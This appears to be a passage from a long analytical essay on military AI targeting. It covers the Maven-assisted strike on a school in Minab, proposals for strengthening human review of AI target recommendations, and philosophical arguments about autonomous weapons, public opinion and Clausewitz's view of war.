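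Cooper's statement and the press reports can both be true. The drafted justifications may matter more than the ranking, because they give a machine's recommendation to the lawyers who are supposed to check the other recommendations. A lawyer who starts from a finished argument that a strike is lawful has to look for what it leaves out, which is harder than spotting a mistake in it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

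On the war's first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound.

Counts of the dead differ. In March, Military Times reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) says Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and the unborn child of one of them. Bloomberg later reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

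The most detailed account is Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who described a series of smaller failures rather than a single catastrophic decision. American records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017 and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and painted walls. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

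The site went into Maven under its old classification, along with the other potential targets, and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such lists, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. The officials said some officers at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure.

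Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times reports that former military officials blamed people rather than AI, because people had maintained the outdated data.

None of the published evidence shows that an AI system chose the school on its own or mistook children for soldiers. There is good evidence that Maven played a part in the planning. The claim that staff relied on it too heavily is more than speculation, since it comes from officials close to the inquiry, but nobody can check it without the report. A better image classifier would not have helped unless somebody had run it on a recent image. Information is one of the four conditions for a real check, and the approving officer did not have the information that the building was a school. More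 time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look at a new image or search for the school's website.

By mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had neither released its report on the Iran school strike nor publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. The inquiry had begun in March, and officials said it had been almost complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the elections, though the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. Members of both houses of Congress had introduced bills to force the report's release.

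Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day. The mission said that the failure to verify the target in Minab "went beyond negligence". Its report does not bind any court.

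### The case that speed rules out individual approval

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Critics of military AI usually take this as a reason to slow down, while many officers conclude that approving each attack suits only slower wars.

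Their best example is missile defence, where a ship's crew may have only seconds to act. Drone swarms create a similar problem because there are so many targets to check. Suppose 100 drones will reach a base within a minute, and an operator needs five seconds to check each one. One operator can check 12, so the base would need at least nine operators, even if they never hesitated or checked the same drone twice. If the radio link between an operator and a weapon is jammed, the operator cannot check the weapon's targets at all.

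In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that in such cases commanders exercise their responsibility beforehand, through the rules of engagement and the limits they set. He also writes that if American officers believe China will use AI to decide faster than people can react, hesitation looks dangerous, and armies may field systems before they understand the systems' limits.

The argument for deciding beforehand is sound for a ship's defensive gun but weaker for attacks on the ground. The school in Minab had stood in the same place for years, and a Tomahawk flies at about the speed of an airliner. The deadline came from a decision to strike as many targets as possible before Iran could respond.

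Spreading 1,000 strikes over a month would have given up surprise, which is a legitimate military aim. But staff do not have to check all the targets at once for the missiles to arrive together. A final look at 1,000 targets, at ten minutes each, takes 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for 20 reviewers. Staff could do most of the checking much earlier. If a command kept 10,000 fixed sites in its database (an invented number) and spent half an hour a year on each, it would need 5,000 hours, or about three full-time analysts.

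Mobile targets allow less time for checking than fixed targets but more than incoming missiles. A rocket launcher may drive away within minutes of firing, so the staff cannot study its next position far in advance. They can still decide beforehand which areas are too crowded for a quick decision and require a longer check there, though some launchers will escape as a result. A commander who handles every target as quickly as an incoming missile gives up time that could be used for checking.

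### Slower tempo and caps on reviewers

The most direct remedy is to let the number of available reviewers determine the number of planned attacks. The staffing requirement is simple to calculate:

reviewers needed = (targets per day × minutes per target) ÷ minutes each reviewer works per day

A headquarters that receives 250 proposed targets a day and spends half an hour checking each one needs about 16 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. If it has four, it can properly check 64 targets a day. A cap on approvals would hold the other 186 until a reviewer had time to check them.

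The cap has to apply to approvals, since software will keep producing candidates. It also has to allow enough time for hard cases, because a reviewer with a quota of 16 may rush the review of an apartment block to finish on time. Commanders will dislike a rule that leaves possible targets untouched. They could hire more reviewers or give easy cases, such as an isolated radar, a shorter review. An exception for self-defence would be reasonable, but a headquarters that invoked it every day would in effect have no cap.

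More time helps reviewers little if they see only what the software selects. If an agent has already interpreted the evidence, as Davidovic fears, reviewers may be no better able to check its summary in ten minutes than in one.

### An independent second review

If two reviewers each catch 90 per cent of the wrong targets and their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent get past both. In the earlier example, adding a second reviewer would cut the number missed from 370 to 37.

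Reviewers who use the same database do not make independent mistakes. Suppose a fifth of the 3,700 wrong targets, or 740, look correct in every record the reviewers can see. If each reviewer catches 90 per cent of the other wrong targets still remaining, one reviewer leaves 1,036 wrong targets in total, two leave about 770 and three leave about 743. Adding reviewers soon stops helping, because nobody can find the 740 without new information.

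The school in Minab was probably a target of this kind. Someone had to look outside the database to find the error, and that was part of the job of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which mapped where civilians were and suggested less risky ways to attack. Hegseth had cut the team at Central Command from ten people to one, the Los Angeles Times reports, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Such a review was routine though not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the mistake. But the reviewers would at least have been looking for civilians, while the rest of the staff were looking for Revolutionary Guard facilities.

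Software could also do some of this work. NDTV reports that several targeting experts would like software to automatically compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a person. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. An unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already found some inconsistencies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded such AI checks.

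These checks take little work and are worth having, since a computer can compare thousands of coordinates with a map overnight. But they could also give officers a new reason to miss what the software doesn't flag. Officers who wrongly expected Maven to flag old intelligence would now have a better reason to expect it, and might stop looking for a school that the public map also leaves out. Reviewers should therefore see which sources the software checked and how old they were, and a person should still have to look at a recent image of any target without a flag.

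### Audits with planted errors

An army cannot know whether its reviewers catch 10 or 90 per cent of wrong targets unless it tests them. In airport security, software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, and supervisors record how often the screeners notice. A headquarters could similarly put false targets into its review queue, such as a clinic labelled as a command post, and block them automatically before anyone could attack them.

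The auditors would also have to plant some lawful targets, and vary the hour and the workload. If the catch rate falls from 90 per cent in the morning to 50 per cent after the hundredth target, the headquarters can use that result to set its cap.

The Pentagon's purchasing rules do little to ensure that people can oversee AI targeting. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the Pentagon's pathway for acquiring software, using an imaginary targeting program as a test case. The program's manager would be subject to the policy on responsible AI, but the pathway has no fixed mechanism to verify, before the program enters its execution phase, that meaningful human oversight is technically possible. Requiring an audit result at that point would be a modest change.

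Records of approval times would be useful too, though only as a warning sign. A median of 20 seconds should worry a commander, but an officer can spend ten minutes looking at a screen without checking anything.

### Training officers to disagree

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. One such intervention reduced excessive trust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, a very different task from planning an air strike. Holbrook and colleagues' own results suggest that committing to an answer first may not be enough. All their participants had given an answer before the robot did, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

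Deliberation should help more when the reviewer has evidence to examine. An officer could look at the raw images of a building, write down what it appears to be and who might be inside, and only then see the software's label. If the label conflicts with the officer's assessment, the officer should have to obtain new evidence before approving the strike. This takes longer than reading a score, so it works only if headquarters limits the number of targets.

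Officers also need more choices than "approve" and "reject". According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), an air traffic controller who receives an AI recommendation can accept, override or modify it, ask somebody else to verify it, or switch off the AI function and return to manual procedures. A targeting officer with the same options could, for example, suspend the software for a whole district after finding two bad labels there.

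The West Point results give some hope that training works, but the cadets knew that advice from a human or an AI might be wrong, and they lost nothing by ignoring it. A junior officer on the first night of a war has a superior waiting for the target list. Exercises would have to include an impatient superior and a deadline, and assess how both officers behave when the junior one says no.

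## Whether killing may be left to a machine that obeys the rules

Armies teach officers to question targeting software because the software may be wrong. Suppose an autonomous weapon broke IHL and the ROE less often than soldiers doing the same job. Nobody has shown that such a weapon exists, except perhaps for narrow tasks such as shooting down missiles. But anyone who objected to this weapon would need a reason that doesn't depend on how many mistakes it makes.

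### Arkin's case for delegation

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, claims that robots will fight better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot first. It also doesn't act out of rage or to avenge dead friends. Arkin thinks software can avoid what he calls scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress read new information as confirming what they already expect. His example is the *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an airliner for an attacker. A robot working beside soldiers could also report crimes that they might cover up.

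His main evidence about soldiers comes from a US Army mental-health team's 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. About one in ten said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Fifty-five per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those with low levels.

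Arkin's argument predicts the link with anger. But these are soldiers' own reports from one war, and the one in ten includes people who broke a door or a window. The survey does not establish how often soldiers kill unlawfully, which is the rate a machine would have to beat, and it does not compare soldiers with machines.

Arkin thinks armies might have a moral duty to use machines if the machines spared civilians whom soldiers would have killed, much as some people hold that armies with precision-guided bombs ought to use them in cities. The argument can also be made in law, because the duty of precautions covers the choice of weapon. A commander who has both a platoon and a machine, and knows that the machine would achieve the same result with fewer civilian deaths, seems obliged to send the machine. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) report in *Programmed to Obey* that some legal scholars already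 argue this, provided that somebody remains accountable for the weapon.

Suppose soldiers would unlawfully kill 40 civilians in a campaign and machines would kill 10 (both numbers are invented). Anyone who insists on using soldiers has to justify 30 more deaths. That is hard to do, and objections to leaving killing to machines should be judged by whether they can do it.

One qualification applies even if only results matter. The military ethicist Shannon French, in *War and Technology*, thinks comparing error rates alone may be misguided, because the kind of error matters too. She would not deploy triage software that made fewer mistakes than army medics but consistently underestimated the survival chances of casualties of one race or gender. Similarly, the machine's 10 victims might all belong to one ethnic group whose dress or habits the software classifies as hostile. The machine's overall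 record would still be better, but that group could fairly complain that it was bearing the risk for everyone else's safety.

### Who answers for the machine's mistakes

The best-known objection comes from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The machine had its reasons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, he would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the machine, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

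1. An army can fight justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could neither control nor foresee.
3. The programmer and the commander could neither control nor foresee the choices of a sufficiently autonomous weapon.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
5. An army that uses such a weapon therefore cannot fight justly.

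Sparrow argues that the programmers aren't to blame if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, because the army then accepted the risk. He also compares them to parents, whom we don't blame for what their children do as adults. The commander seems a more natural person to blame because he sent the weapon out, but the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less his order explains what it attacked. Sparrow thinks only something that can suffer can be punished, so switching off the machine or rewriting its code doesn't punish it. The result is a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

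French describes an experiment that illustrates the third premise. Researchers deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to recognise snow. A commander who had seen only such a system's winter test results might have no reason to expect it to fail in spring.

The usual reply is that commanders already answer for weapons they cannot fully predict. A gunner knows that some shells will land wide, but not which ones. If he fires close to a full school and a shell hits it, he is responsible for the children's deaths because he knew the risk. The same goes for an officer who sends out nervous recruits with live ammunition. On this view, Sparrow's third premise is too demanding. A commander can be responsible for a mistake without foreseeing it, as long as he knows how often mistakes of that kind happen and how much harm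 they are likely to do. An army could also require a named officer to accept that risk in writing before each release.

This closes the gap only when the commander was careless. If the officer studied the test results, chose a sensible area and had no warning of trouble, it would be unfair to treat him as a criminal when the weapon bombs the surrendering column. A defender of the machine can call the bombing an accident, like one caused by a shell with a faulty fuse, and armies already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. Sparrow meant his example to rule out that description, because the aircraft worked properly and chose its victims for a reason. How convincing that is depends on whether one thinks a machine can have reasons. If a weapon only matches targets to a profile, "malfunction" seems the better word for what happened.

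Whether a responsible person is needed also depends on the purpose. A state can ground and retest the weapon to prevent another unlawful attack, and it can compensate victims without proving that anybody was at fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts" for harm done by autonomous weapons, modelled on civil liability. But for some people, the whole point of a trial is to let a bereaved family face the wrongdoer, which neither retesting nor compensation does.

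Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, consider the gap especially worrying when AI is used for physical force, because so much is at stake. But the stakes also count against Sparrow. Taken strictly, his first premise implies that 40 unlawful deaths for which somebody could answer are better than 10 for which nobody could, and few people would accept this. It is also often optimistic to assume that somebody could answer for the deaths, as the aftermath of the Minab strike suggests. The objection is a good reason to settle who answers for a weapon before anyone launches it, but it is not strong enough to rule out a weapon that would save 30 lives.

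### Killing without grasping what a life is

Some opponents would object even if an officer were accountable for every machine. They think that when a machine decides to kill someone, that person suffers a wrong they would not have suffered if a soldier had shot them. This objection concerns how the decision to kill is made, so it doesn't depend on how sophisticated the technology is, as Taddeo and Blanchard explain.

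The argument starts from the idea that taking a life is permissible only if whoever decides to take it can understand what is being taken. A machine can detect a person, classify him and predict his movements, but it cannot understand that he has a life that matters to him. So a machine that decides to kill him treats him as a thing, even when the attack is lawful and hits nobody else.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that any system of justice for human beings has to rely on human reason, and that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes". Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, wrote that someone whom an autonomous weapon is about to kill "is reduced to being an object that has to be destroyed". The victim cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, even in vain, because there is only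 a machine on the other side.

Heyns had some success in turning this into law. He read the right to life as a right to a life with dignity, and in 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which he and Shany were then members, adopted that reading in its general comment on the right to life. The committee said that weapons lacking human compassion and judgment raise difficult legal and ethical questions. It said states should not develop or use them unless they had first established that their use complies with the right to life and other international law, but it left open whether any such weapon could comply.

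The obvious reply to the dignity objection is that shells and mines don't understand what a life is either. An artillery crew may fire at a map reference 20 kilometres away and never see the people it kills, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If being killed by something without understanding violates a person's dignity, then most deaths in modern war violated it long before anyone built an autonomous weapon.

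Asaro and Heyns can answer that a person decided to fire the shell and could understand what it would do. But a person also decides to launch an autonomous weapon. Shany and Shereshevsky, who are also uneasy about these weapons, admit that it is unclear how a soldier's decision on the battlefield differs morally from the decisions of those who programmed and deployed the machine.

A better answer is that a gunner picks a place and the shell lands there or near it, while an autonomous weapon that targets people compares individuals with a profile and selects some of them to kill. This difference is real, but it is hard to see why it makes things worse for the person killed, since someone killed in a barrage gets no individual consideration at all. The mine is a poor example for either side, because it cannot tell a soldier from a child and the machine in this argument can.

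The dignity objection also bears on human decisions. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds, as in the disputed reports about Lavender, is able to understand what a life is but isn't using that ability. If dignity requires someone to actually consider the victim as a person, his approval fails as badly as the machine's decision does. Perhaps dignity requires only that he have the ability, but then it isn't obvious what the victim gains from it.

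Supporters of the dignity argument can accept that their view may lead to more deaths, just as many people believe that surgeons may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. But killing the patient is wrong in itself, while a strike on an enemy fighter is lawful whether a soldier or a machine carries it out. The 30 civilians whom the soldiers would have killed also have dignity, and being shot by a frightened or vengeful soldier hardly respects it. The dignity argument therefore seems too weak to outweigh a large saving of civilian lives. It has more force where the saving is small or doubtful and the weapon is meant to attack people. It has very little bearing on weapons that attack missiles or empty launchers.

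### The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can follow IHL at least as well as soldiers, but still object. They start from the point that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them.

Their main illustration comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who collected stories of soldiers who declined to shoot. In one, George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, sees an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, and shooting this man would have broken no rule. He didn't fire, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature and no longer like a fascist.

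If no human can intervene, an autonomous weapon attacks whatever meets its conditions. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that once it is launched, neither the people who sent it nor the people it finds can reasonably believe the outcome might change. They think this loss matters because human dignity includes the sense that nobody's life is predetermined, least of all at the point of death. The loss also changes war as a whole, because soldiers use only part of the force the law allows, while machines could use all of it, against every lawful target, all the time.

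To illustrate that last point, again with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 lawful attacks are possible in the campaign, each expected to kill 0.2 civilians, which is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Soldiers carry out 700 of them and forgo the rest for various reasons, while the machines carry out all 1,000.

| | Soldiers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful attacks carried out | 700 | 1,000 |
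| Civilians killed in lawful attacks | 140 | 200 |
| Civilians killed unlawfully | 40 | 10 |
| All civilians killed | 180 | 210 |

Machines that obey the law better than soldiers do could still kill more civilians, and more enemy soldiers, if the army attacks more often because it has them. So the claim that better compliance creates a duty to use machines needs the extra premise that the army would not attack more often with them.

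Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their argument could be overridden if autonomous weapons greatly reduced the harm of war. They would put the burden of proving this in the Article 36 review on the state that wants the weapon. This position is more modest and more defensible than a ban.

### Cruelty, and mercy by order

The first reply to the argument from discretion is that soldiers use their freedom both well and badly. Arkin's survey gives many examples of bad use. Shany and Shereshevsky raise the same problem for arguments based on compassion, since soldiers also act out of anger and cruelty. They believe their own position avoids the problem because they value the ability to choose, whatever the soldier's motive.

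A partial answer is that declining to shoot Orwell's runner is lawful and murdering a prisoner is not, so one can defend the freedom to do the first without defending the second. But in practice, an army cannot give soldiers one freedom without the other. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between some of the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. His refusal to go along is one of the best examples of human discretion in war. But if the soldiers had been machines that obeyed the rules, there would have been no massacre for him to stop.

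Lawful mercy can be unfair too. Orwell spared a man in whom he recognised himself. Soldiers probably recognise themselves more easily in enemies who look and dress as they do.

The second reply is that commanders can write restraint into the ROE. They could forbid a machine to attack anyone who is unarmed, undressed, asleep or running away, although the law often allows these attacks. They could cap the machines at 700 attacks, or forbid any strike likely to kill a civilian. Arkin's governor already has some of this restraint, because it fires only if an order obliges it to. Such rules could spare more people than the occasional kindness of a tired soldier, and would do so reliably.

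Shany and Shereshevsky agree that machines built to show restraint would weaken their argument, although they see few signs that states plan to build any. They add, correctly, that the machine's mercy would be scripted in advance. But more is lost than uncertainty. If an engineer made the machine spare one lawful target in twenty at random, everyone it found would have some reason to hope until the last moment, yet hardly anyone would think this restored the mercy Orwell showed. His mercy seems to matter because he noticed something about the man in front of him and treated it as a reason to spare him. Rules can cover the reasons people think of beforehand, and probably nobody would have thought to include a man holding up his trousers.

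French tells a story that is often more useful than Orwell's because more was at stake. In Somalia in 1992, US Marine colonel Michael Campbell had orders to destroy three tanks on the edge of a poor neighbourhood. As his unit came into range, the tanks' turrets turned towards it. His superiors on the radio and his men around him urged him to fire. He refused, without quite knowing why. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The crews had abandoned the tanks overnight, and the children had been playing in them.

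French argues that a targeting system that labelled the tanks a threat would have made it even harder for Campbell to wait. But the story could also support Arkin's position. A robot tank could have waited without risking a crew, though the infantry beside it would still have been at risk. Campbell's doubt about the threat also proved correct, so his case is partly one of good identification. If something odd in the way the turrets moved alerted him, software might one day learn to detect it. Orwell's case is different because he had identified the man correctly.

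### Refusing an order

Discretion also matters because a government that wants to do something monstrous needs people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. Machines that behave well do not replace this check. Taddeo and Blanchard mention the worry that autonomous weapons would let leaders wage war without overcoming the objections of their own military personnel or of the public, who would have fewer soldiers at risk.

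A machine that obeys the law would refuse an unlawful order more reliably than a frightened conscript, but it obeys whatever version of the rules its owners have loaded. A government that controls the software can change the definition of a lawful target overnight, in every weapon at once. To get the same result from 10,000 soldiers, it would have to persuade or threaten each of them, and some would disclose it. Assuming that the machine follows IHL therefore also means assuming that the people in charge of it want it to. This seems to be the strongest form of the argument from discretion, since it doesn't rest on the value of a moment's hesitation. It requires that enough people remain in a position to refuse when the rules themselves become criminal, but not that a human approve every shot at a missile.

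Addressing the argument from responsibility can strengthen the argument from discretion. Sparrow objects that nobody can foresee what the weapon will do, while Shany and Shereshevsky object that what it will do is already fixed. Both can be true, since the software can determine a result that still surprises the commander. But making a weapon more predictable, which makes it easier to hold a commander responsible, also leaves the fate of the people it attacks even less open.

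Shany and Shereshevsky require little of the human who would restore discretion. The person need only be able to intervene at some point during the attack, so someone who just watches and can stop it is enough. They also exempt decision-support systems, because an officer who nearly always follows the software can still formally refuse. They compare him to a soldier who commits crimes under pressure from his comrades and whom courts still hold responsible. Davidovic would find this standard far too lenient. It also fits poorly with Shany and Shereshevsky's own reason for caring about discretion, because a man on a target list has little to hope for from an officer who approves every name, even if the officer could in theory reject one.

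### What people in nine countries think

It is uncertain whether any of this amounts to a legal duty. Shany and Shereshevsky find some support for human control in the Martens clause, a treaty provision more than a century old that covers cases without a specific rule. They find more in human rights law. They would prefer states to agree on a new rule, because lawyers who derive new duties from the principle of humanity may encourage others to derive new permissions from military necessity. The Martens clause also refers to "the dictates of the public conscience", so it is reasonable to ask what the public thinks.

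Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal and three lethal, and each group ranged from advice to full automation. The table gives average ratings for three of the six uses. Its last column shows average agreement, also from 1 to 7, that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

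| Country | Analyse satellite images | Suggest attacks during combat | Destroy enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
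| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

In every country, people liked the lethal uses less than the non-lethal ones, and fully autonomous killing least of all. With the nine countries weighted equally, removing the human lowered the average rating by about 0.4 points for lethal uses and by less than 0.1 for non-lethal ones. But Britain was the only country where the average rating for autonomous killing fell below 4, the middle of the scale.

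The last two columns are hard to reconcile. In Spain, for example, people agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions alone, yet rated a machine that does so at nearly 5 out of 7. Many respondents must have approved of both. The wording may explain some of this, since the survey described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", and a reader could picture it shooting at tanks on an empty plain. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition. People also find it easy to agree with a principle when they aren't asked to weigh it against anything else.

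The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was good for society in general. More hawkish respondents were also more favourable. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to ratings of the six uses taken together, but it did matter for autonomous killing. There, a typical difference (one standard deviation) in opposition went with a rating 0.17 points lower, while a typical difference in perceived benefits went with a rating 0.74 points higher. Oddly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think their country needs a dangerous technology if its enemies will have it, though the survey could not test this.

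Small differences between countries in the results may reflect translation or differences in how people answer surveys. The survey did not include people in Ukraine, Russia or Israel, who have more direct experience of such weapons. About 1,100 respondents rated none of the six uses, mostly because they felt unable to judge, and people with principled objections were more likely to be in this group. The averages in the table exclude the group, so they probably overstate support slightly.

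These figures can't settle the moral question, because a majority can be wrong about who may be killed and how. A government could use them to argue that the public conscience doesn't forbid autonomous weapons, and a campaigner could use the last column to argue that it does. Opinion is better evidence of what people will tolerate. The shared dislike of autonomous killing in countries as different as China and Finland suggests that the unease doesn't come only from Western campaigning, and anyone who thinks the unease is mistaken should be able to explain its source.

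The survey had no question about a machine that obeys the rules better than soldiers do, which is the machine in this argument. A respondent who gave autonomous killing a 2 may have been thinking of dignity, or of a robot shooting the wrong people. Jungherr and colleagues suggest experiments that vary the degree of human oversight and the results on the battlefield. Researchers could tell half the respondents that a weapon kills as many civilians as soldiers do, and the other half that it kills a quarter as many. If most of the opposition disappeared in the second group, then most of it came from concern about mistakes.

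## War as a contest of wills, and whether a will can be delegated

The objections to autonomous killing discussed so far concern the people a machine attacks and the people who should answer for it, but another concerns war itself. If war is a struggle between human wills, an army that hands the fighting to machines may cause great destruction without waging war. The usual authority for this view of war is Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon. His widow published his unfinished book *On War* in 1832, the year after he died.

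### Force, will and policy in *On War*

Clausewitz defines war as an act of force to compel an enemy to do our will. He compares it to a duel and pictures two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other so that he cannot go on resisting. In war, each side tries to overcome the enemy's resistance in order to make him accept something, such as the loss of a province.

The enemy has a will too. A craftsman works on lifeless material, but in war, Clausewitz writes, the will acts on something alive that reacts. He treats the enemy's power to resist as a product:

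resistance = available means × strength of will

An army can win by destroying the enemy's means of fighting, such as his tanks, or by convincing him that more fighting is pointless. A staff can count those means, at least roughly, but can only estimate the enemy's will from the strength of his motives. Clausewitz calls courage, public feeling and the commander's talent "moral forces", meaning psychological ones. He compares physical forces to the wooden hilt of a sword and moral forces to its blade.

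War is also an instrument of policy. The value of the object a government fights for should determine how much it sacrifices and for how long. Once the sacrifice exceeds that value, the government should give up the object and make peace. Hatred can keep a people fighting past that point, and chance can upset anyone's calculations. Clausewitz calls passion, chance and policy a trinity, and thinks a theory that ignores any of them will fail. Without passion, he says, two governments could compare figures for their strength instead of fighting, in "a kind of war by algebra". He thought the wars of his own time had refuted the theorists who were moving toward that idea.

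### War's nature and its character

Military writers usually distinguish the nature of war from its character. Its character includes weapons, tactics and who fights, and changes all the time. Its nature is whatever makes it war, and most followers of Clausewitz say this stays the same.

On that view, AI is part of war's character. *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Compagnoni, 2023) summarises an argument by the strategist Baptiste Alloui-Cros, made in the same magazine, that AI is a tool that speeds things up but cannot make complex decisions. Alloui-Cros also argued that AI has human biases and works on human problems, and that people can always choose the course of a war.

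The distinction between war's nature and its character is useful only if something could count as a change in war's nature. If a writer treats every new development as a change in character, war's nature is unchanging by definition. Clausewitz's definition of war suggests a better test, which is whether someone is still using force to make someone else give in.

### The argument from will

In its simplest form, the objection to delegating war runs as follows:

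1. War is a contest between wills, in which each side uses force to make the other give in.
2. Only a being that can choose its ends, suffer loss and give in has a will of this kind.
3. Machines can do none of these things.
4. Machines can therefore carry out violence, but they cannot wage war.

The claim that war is a contest between wills fits most wars. It fits a war of extermination less well, because the attacker wants the enemy gone and does not need his consent. A bigger difficulty is that the wills belong to political communities. A conscript may not care about the province his government wants, and the government still wants it if a machine replaces him.

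Soldiers' wills also matter because an army can stop fighting before its government does. In the autumn of 1918, German sailors refused to sail for a last battle against the British, and their mutiny spread into a revolution that brought down the Kaiser. Nobody could expect a fleet of machines to mutiny, so a government with such a fleet could go on fighting after its people wanted to stop.

The second premise combines three abilities: choosing the ends of a war, suffering loss, and giving in. People and institutions often have some of these without the others. A private does not choose the ends but can suffer and surrender. A government chooses the ends and can give in, while its citizens suffer most of the losses. But someone on each side must be able to suffer loss, or the enemy has no way to coerce that side. Clausewitz says that to coerce an enemy, you must make his situation worse than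 the sacrifice you demand of him. An army therefore cannot coerce something that cannot be worse off, though it can destroy or disable it.

Giving in looks easy to program. Engineers could make a swarm of drones turn back after losing half its number, but the swarm would be following a rule about numbers, and as far as anybody knows, the losses would not be bad for the drones. Language-model agents already set their own sub-goals, though their overall goals still come largely from the people who instruct them. The third premise is therefore strongest on suffering and weakest on choosing ends, which depends on technology that is changing quickly.

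Even if all the premises hold, they show only that a machine cannot be a party to a war. People can still wage war with machines, as they did with catapults, which could not be parties either. The remaining question is how many decisions people can delegate while the war remains theirs. A commander can let a weapon choose which of two launchers to hit first. It is harder to delegate decisions about the war's aim, how much to sacrifice for it and when to stop, because a government that no longer makes those decisions has very little will left to impose.

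### People behind the software

One answer to the objection is that a machine only extends the will of the people who made it. The French Ministry of Defence's ethics committee argued in its 2021 opinion that even an autonomous weapon runs on software whose rules people write, including any rule that lets the software disregard other rules. According to the committee, some experts consider the phrase "modify its own programming" a contradiction, since a person must have programmed that ability. The committee also removed words such as "intelligent" from its descriptions of machines because it thought human terms misled people about what weapons do.

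This is a useful correction to talk of robots with intentions, and it means that a government cannot disown an attack by saying that the weapon decided. But it does not settle whose will the weapon carries out. A company's engineers may have written the rules two years before the war, and the commander who launches the weapon may know little about them. With a neural network, engineers choose the training data and the goal, but nobody writes the resulting rules. The committee evidently saw this problem, because it rejected weapons that can act outside the framework set by the command, even though people would have programmed them to do so.

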